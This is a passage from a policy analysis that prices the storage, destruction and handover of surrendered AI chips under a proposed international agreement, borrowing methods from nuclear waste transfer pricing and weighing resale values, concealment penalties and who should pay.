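| Cost inflation | None | Assumption |
| Risk premium | 40% | Assumption, between Germany's 35.47% and Belgium's 52.83% |

The storage figure covers four sites with 25,000 chips each, with each site spending a hypothetical $2 million a year on guards and $0.5 million on two resident inspectors. It excludes rent and repairs, so it is probably low. The destruction figure is the labour cost if a team shreds 100 chips a day.

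If S is the yearly cost of storing a chip, D is the cost of destroying it and n is the number of years in storage, then:

Price per chip = 1.4 × [S × (1 − 1.03^−n) / 0.03 + D / 1.03^n]

| Option | Cost before premium | Price with premium | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate destruction | $10 million | $14 million | $140 |
| 10 years' storage, then destruction | $93 million | $130 million | $1,300 |
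| 30 years' storage, then destruction | $200 million | $280 million | $2,800 |
| Storage with no end date | $333 million | $467 million | $4,700 |

Immediate destruction is by far the cheapest option, but one team would need about four years (1,000 working days) to shred all the chips. Guarding the average chip for its two-year wait would cost about $200, twice as much as shredding it. Ten teams could finish in 100 working days for the same labour cost.

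### How cost and time change the price

The next table gives the price per chip, including the premium, at three levels of yearly cost:

| Yearly cost per chip | 10 years | 30 years | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $340 | $610 | $930 |
| $100 | $1,300 | $2,800 | $4,700 |
| $500 | $6,100 | $13,800 | $23,300 |

A yearly cost of $20 per chip would cover the guards if all 100,000 chips were in one place, while $500 per chip would be consistent with twenty sites of 5,000 chips each. At a store for only 500 chips, the same guards would cost $4,000 per chip per year, and the ten-year price would be about $48,000 per chip. The state should therefore decide how many sites it will use before it debates the discount rate. Lowering that rate from 3% to 2% adds only about 6% to the cost of ten years' storage, because most of the bills come early.

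Assuming flat costs favours whoever pays the transfer price, because storage costs are mostly wages, which are likely to rise over thirty years. If costs rise by 2% a year, as Belgium assumed for its waste, the ten-year price rises to about $1,450 per chip and the thirty-year price to about $3,730. Thirty years' storage would then cost $266 million before any premium. A state that had charged $280 million on the assumption of flat costs would have only about $14 million left for other overruns.

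The premium protects better against a longer agreement than against inflation. If costs stayed flat, the ten-year price would pay for almost sixteen years of storage and then destruction.

### What the chips are worth

The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, 100,000 new chips would cost $3.1 billion. The base case price of ten years' storage is about 4% of that amount, and the price of thirty years' storage is about 9%.

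Used chips are harder to value. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* gives $15,000 to $20,000 for a retired chip of this class, though HOBI has an interest in the resale business. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts the median asking price for new H100 servers at $40,555 per chip, including the rest of the server. The highest asking price it lists for refurbished H100s is 1.73 times the lowest, and sellers may accept less than they ask.

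At HOBI's prices, 100,000 used H100s are worth $1.5 billion to $2 billion. The $500 million difference between those figures is more than the price of storing all the chips indefinitely. A large sale could also push the price down. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that buyers on a new marketplace have asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, so 100,000 chips would be more than any one of them wanted.

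Older chips are worth much less but cost just as much to guard. In October 2026 a reseller advertised a retired cluster with 9,600 A100s, the generation before the H100, for $59.7 million. TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs* includes an estimate of about $24 million for the A100s, or $2,500 each. A similar A100 card cost $10,000 to $12,000 new, according to IntuitionLabs. Even $2,500 may be too high, because the listing ended without a confirmed sale, according to Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay*.

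At $2,500, an A100 is worth about as much as 25 years of storage, so its value would cover ten years but not thirty. At $15,000, an H100 would be worth more than three times the price of storing it indefinitely.

#### Why the resale value could change quickly

Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage, after which prices fell sharply. H100 rents recovered, although until late 2025 most of the market had expected them to drop considerably as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

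Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026. A Russian report on the firm's figures, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54%. That number may be the gap between actual rents and a steady six-year decline in value, mistaken for the rise since January. According to the same report, the V100, an Nvidia chip almost ten years old, can still run some medium-sized language models.

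Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that each new generation, arriving every 12 to 18 months, lowers what buyers will pay for old chips. The events of 2026 are evidence against this over a single year, but they are weak evidence about the next ten. An agreement would also disturb the market, since a ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips and a cap on production would reduce supply.

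The state and the owners should fix the valuation date in advance. One option is to use the average price over the year before the governments announced the agreement, calculated separately for each model and condition. In a rising market this would pay owners somewhat less than the current price, but nobody could profit by buying up old chips after the announcement.

### Terms for the handover

A chip agreement needs transfer criteria like those for nuclear waste, and it also has to stop owners from keeping chips back.

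| Term | What the owner must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and count | List every chip by model and serial number, and let the state switch it on to check its cryptographic key | The owner remains responsible for the chip |
| Working condition | Allow an independent test | The state pays the price for a broken chip |
| Data | Remove or erase all drives | The state erases them and charges the owner |
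| Chain of custody | Seal the containers and record everyone who holds them | The owner bears any loss before intake |
| Undeclared chips | Declare all chips by the deadline | The owner loses the chips and pays a charge for each one |
| Concealment | Disclose known defects, replacements and lenders' claims | The state can recover its costs at any time |

Inspectors need a record to check the count of surrendered chips against. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues requires each government to update its register of chips at least every 90 days. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, partly to prevent anyone from stockpiling unregistered chips. With such a registry, inspectors could compare the chips that arrive with the chips the owner bought.

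The condition test affects the price but not whether the state accepts the chip, because someone could repair a broken one. Compute Exchange (2026), which runs the marketplace for used chips, already offers independent checks of quality and condition before a sale. Estimates of chip failure rates vary widely. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, puts the rate in modern data centres at about 9% a year, twenty times the 0.45% replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite. The state therefore shouldn't pay the working-chip price for 100,000 chips before testing them.

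A team that tests 1,000 chips a day needs 100 working days to test 100,000 chips. With a five-day week, that takes about 140 days, which is longer than the draft's 120-day deadline for moving chips into declared facilities. The state could accept sealed containers earlier and leave the owner responsible for their contents until they are tested, much as Germany's storage company can accept waste before it meets the final criteria.

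The draft requires 14 days' notice of the move, approval from the coalition's technical body and a chance for inspectors to watch. Because the owner chooses the carrier, it should insure the chips until they pass the intake test.

Lenders may also have rights over the chips. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to xAI that lets the lenders take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs and rent it out if the company defaults. If a state paid the owner in full for chips like these, the lenders could still demand them. The owner should have to disclose such claims before the handover, and the state should pay the lenders first.

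The right to recover costs should have no time limit if the owner supplied replicas or false serial numbers. Belgium's five-year limit on claims over badly conditioned waste would be a poor model, because a replica in a sealed box could go unnoticed for much longer. Claims over honest inventory mistakes could expire after a year or two, so that the owner does not remain liable indefinitely for a clerical error.

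### How large the charge for hidden chips must be

In Belgium, Electrabel pays a fee if it hands over too much waste. A charge for AI chips should instead apply when an owner hands over too few, and it has to exceed what the owner could gain by hiding the rest.

Black-market prices show how large that gain could be. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, cites Chinese traders who told the *Financial Times* that they sell a server with eight Blackwell chips for about $1.1 million, compared with $400,000 in the United States. The Insider's *В Китае открыто продают запрещенные к экспорту в Китай чипы Nvidia*, which summarises a later *Washington Post* report, gives prices of about $3 million in Shenzhen and $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. One trader said demand becomes very low once the price passes a certain point.

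Let q be the chance that inspectors find a hidden chip, B its black-market price and K what the owner would receive for declaring it. Hiding stops being profitable when:

Charge = [(1 − q) × B − K] / q

Suppose the H100 has a legal resale price of $15,000 and sells for 2.75 times that on the black market. The charge then depends heavily on whether the state compensates owners who declare:

| Chance of finding a hidden chip | Owner receives $15,000 minus $1,300 for storage | Owner receives nothing and pays $1,300 |
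|---|---|---|
| 50% | $14,000 | $44,000 |
| 10% | $234,000 | $384,000 |

If the black-market price is 5.5 times the legal one, the smallest figure in the table rises from $14,000 to about $55,000. If inspectors rarely find hidden chips, the charge would have to be so high that a small company would go bankrupt before paying it. The state would also have to rely on criminal penalties and rewards for whistleblowers.

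Some holders already have a reason not to register their chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Chinese law does not ban the sale of these chips, according to The Insider, but holders may fear American penalties if they register them. A short amnesty would probably bring in more of these chips than a high charge.

### Who should pay

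#### The owner, by deduction

The simplest arrangement is for the state to buy the chips and subtract the transfer price from the compensation:

| Payment to the owner | H100 worth $15,000 | A100 worth $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate destruction | $14,860 | $2,360 |
| 10 years' storage | $13,700 | $1,200 |
| 30 years' storage | $12,200 | Owner owes $300 |

If the state deducts the cost of storage from the compensation it pays, it doesn't have to collect that money later, when the owner may be bankrupt. But where the law requires compensation at full market value, as the US Constitution may, a court might not let the government deduct the cost of storage that it ordered. For an A100, deducting thirty years of storage would leave the owner owing money for surrendering a working chip.

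Unlike nuclear operators, who created their waste, most chip owners bought and used their hardware lawfully. There is still a case for charging them, because they earned money from hardware that, by the agreement's reasoning, contributed to a serious danger. Some also knew about the danger. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, describing superintelligence in 2015 as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A company whose leaders say such things would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen restrictions on its chips.

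But only a few owners trained the most advanced models. A university with 24 H100s did nothing to create the danger, and a rule that charged every owner would treat it like a leading AI company. The public would also be changing the law for its own protection, which is normally a reason for the public to pay. Even nuclear operators received some protection against policy changes. The European Commission's *Lifetime extension of two nuclear reactors (Doel 4 and Tihange 3)* (2024) records that the Belgian deal shares the cost of future laws that single out nuclear operators. Chip owners have no such contract, but their claim to protection is at least as good.

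The reply is stronger if the state takes the chips permanently. If owners keep their title and can get the chips back, charging them for storage is much fairer, because they are paying to keep something valuable. The state could let owners either sell at the assessed price or keep the title and pay for storage.

Few owners would keep title to an H100 on those terms. They would give up $15,000 now and pay $1,300 for ten years' storage. At 3% a year, that $16,300 would grow to about $21,900, so the chip would have to be worth more than that after ten years for the owner to come out ahead. The draft lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice, so owners who did keep title should get their unused storage money back if the agreement ended early.

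#### The state that ordered the surrender

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency argues that whoever controls a cost should be liable for it. By that argument, the state should pay for storage, because it chooses the sites, hires the guards and decides when to destroy the chips. It would then have a reason to combine small stores and to destroy chips no longer worth guarding. But it could also save money by posting too few guards, and other countries would share the danger if thieves got in.

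#### The members jointly

All members benefit if the chips stay out of use, so they could share the cost. If the United States and China split the ten-year price equally, each would pay $65 million. But if other countries pay for storage, a government has little reason to limit the number of worthless chips it hands over.

Compensation is even harder to share. SMM's *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million* reports an asking price of 145,000 yuan (about $21,000) per chip for used A100 servers in China. The American listing implied only $2,500 per chip, although those A100s had half the memory and the estimate excluded the rest of the server. A joint fund that compensated owners at local prices could pay several times as much for similar chips in China, partly because export controls raise prices there.

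A better division would charge each party for what it controls. The owner would pay to erase the data, pack the chips and fix any failure to meet the handover terms. The state that ordered the surrender would pay for the compensation and the guards. The members would pay for the inspectors, who protect everyone. In the base case, the members would then pay about $24 million of the $130 million, and the state would pay $106 million.

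Compensating the owners is by far the largest expense. At HOBI's prices, it comes to 12 to 15 times the price of ten years' storage, so governments should settle who will pay it before they negotiate over guarding the chips.

### Where the nuclear method stops working

An H100's resale value is larger and less certain than its storage cost, which is not true of nuclear waste. A formula designed to stop a plant operator from underpaying the state to take its waste cannot be used to tell whether the state is paying too much for chips.

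The state may also want to use the chips it stores. If it rented out a stored H100 half the time at a hypothetical $1 an hour, it would earn $4,380 a year. Electricity would cost about $700 if the chip drew full power all year. The remaining $3,680 is almost three times the price of storing the chip for ten years, so a finance ministry could easily come to see the stockpile as an asset.

The military temptation is greater. According to Scher and colleagues, 100,000 H100s working together could complete a training run at the draft's ban threshold in less than three hours. A government would first have to unpack, install and power the stored chips, which could take months, but keeping them all on one site to save on guards would make this work easier. The custodian should need the other members' approval to switch any chip on, and any income should go to a joint fund so that the custodian does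 not profit from asking for approval.

The other major difference is that the state can destroy chips if storing them proves more expensive than expected, whereas it has to keep looking after nuclear waste. Suppose it charges $1,300 to store a chip for ten years, then discovers that guarding the chip costs $500 a year instead of $100. Storing it for all ten years would cost about $4,300 in present value, so the state would lose $3,000. If it destroyed the chip after one year, it would spend about $580 in total and have more than $700 left.

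If the state had the right to destroy the chips at short notice, it could charge for a year or two at a time and would hardly need a premium. An owner who wanted the chips kept could continue paying. If the payments stopped, the state could sell the chips to a monitored data centre or shred them. The 40% premium makes sense mainly when the agreement forbids destruction or another government can veto it, because the state may then have to guard the chips for as long as the governments disagree.
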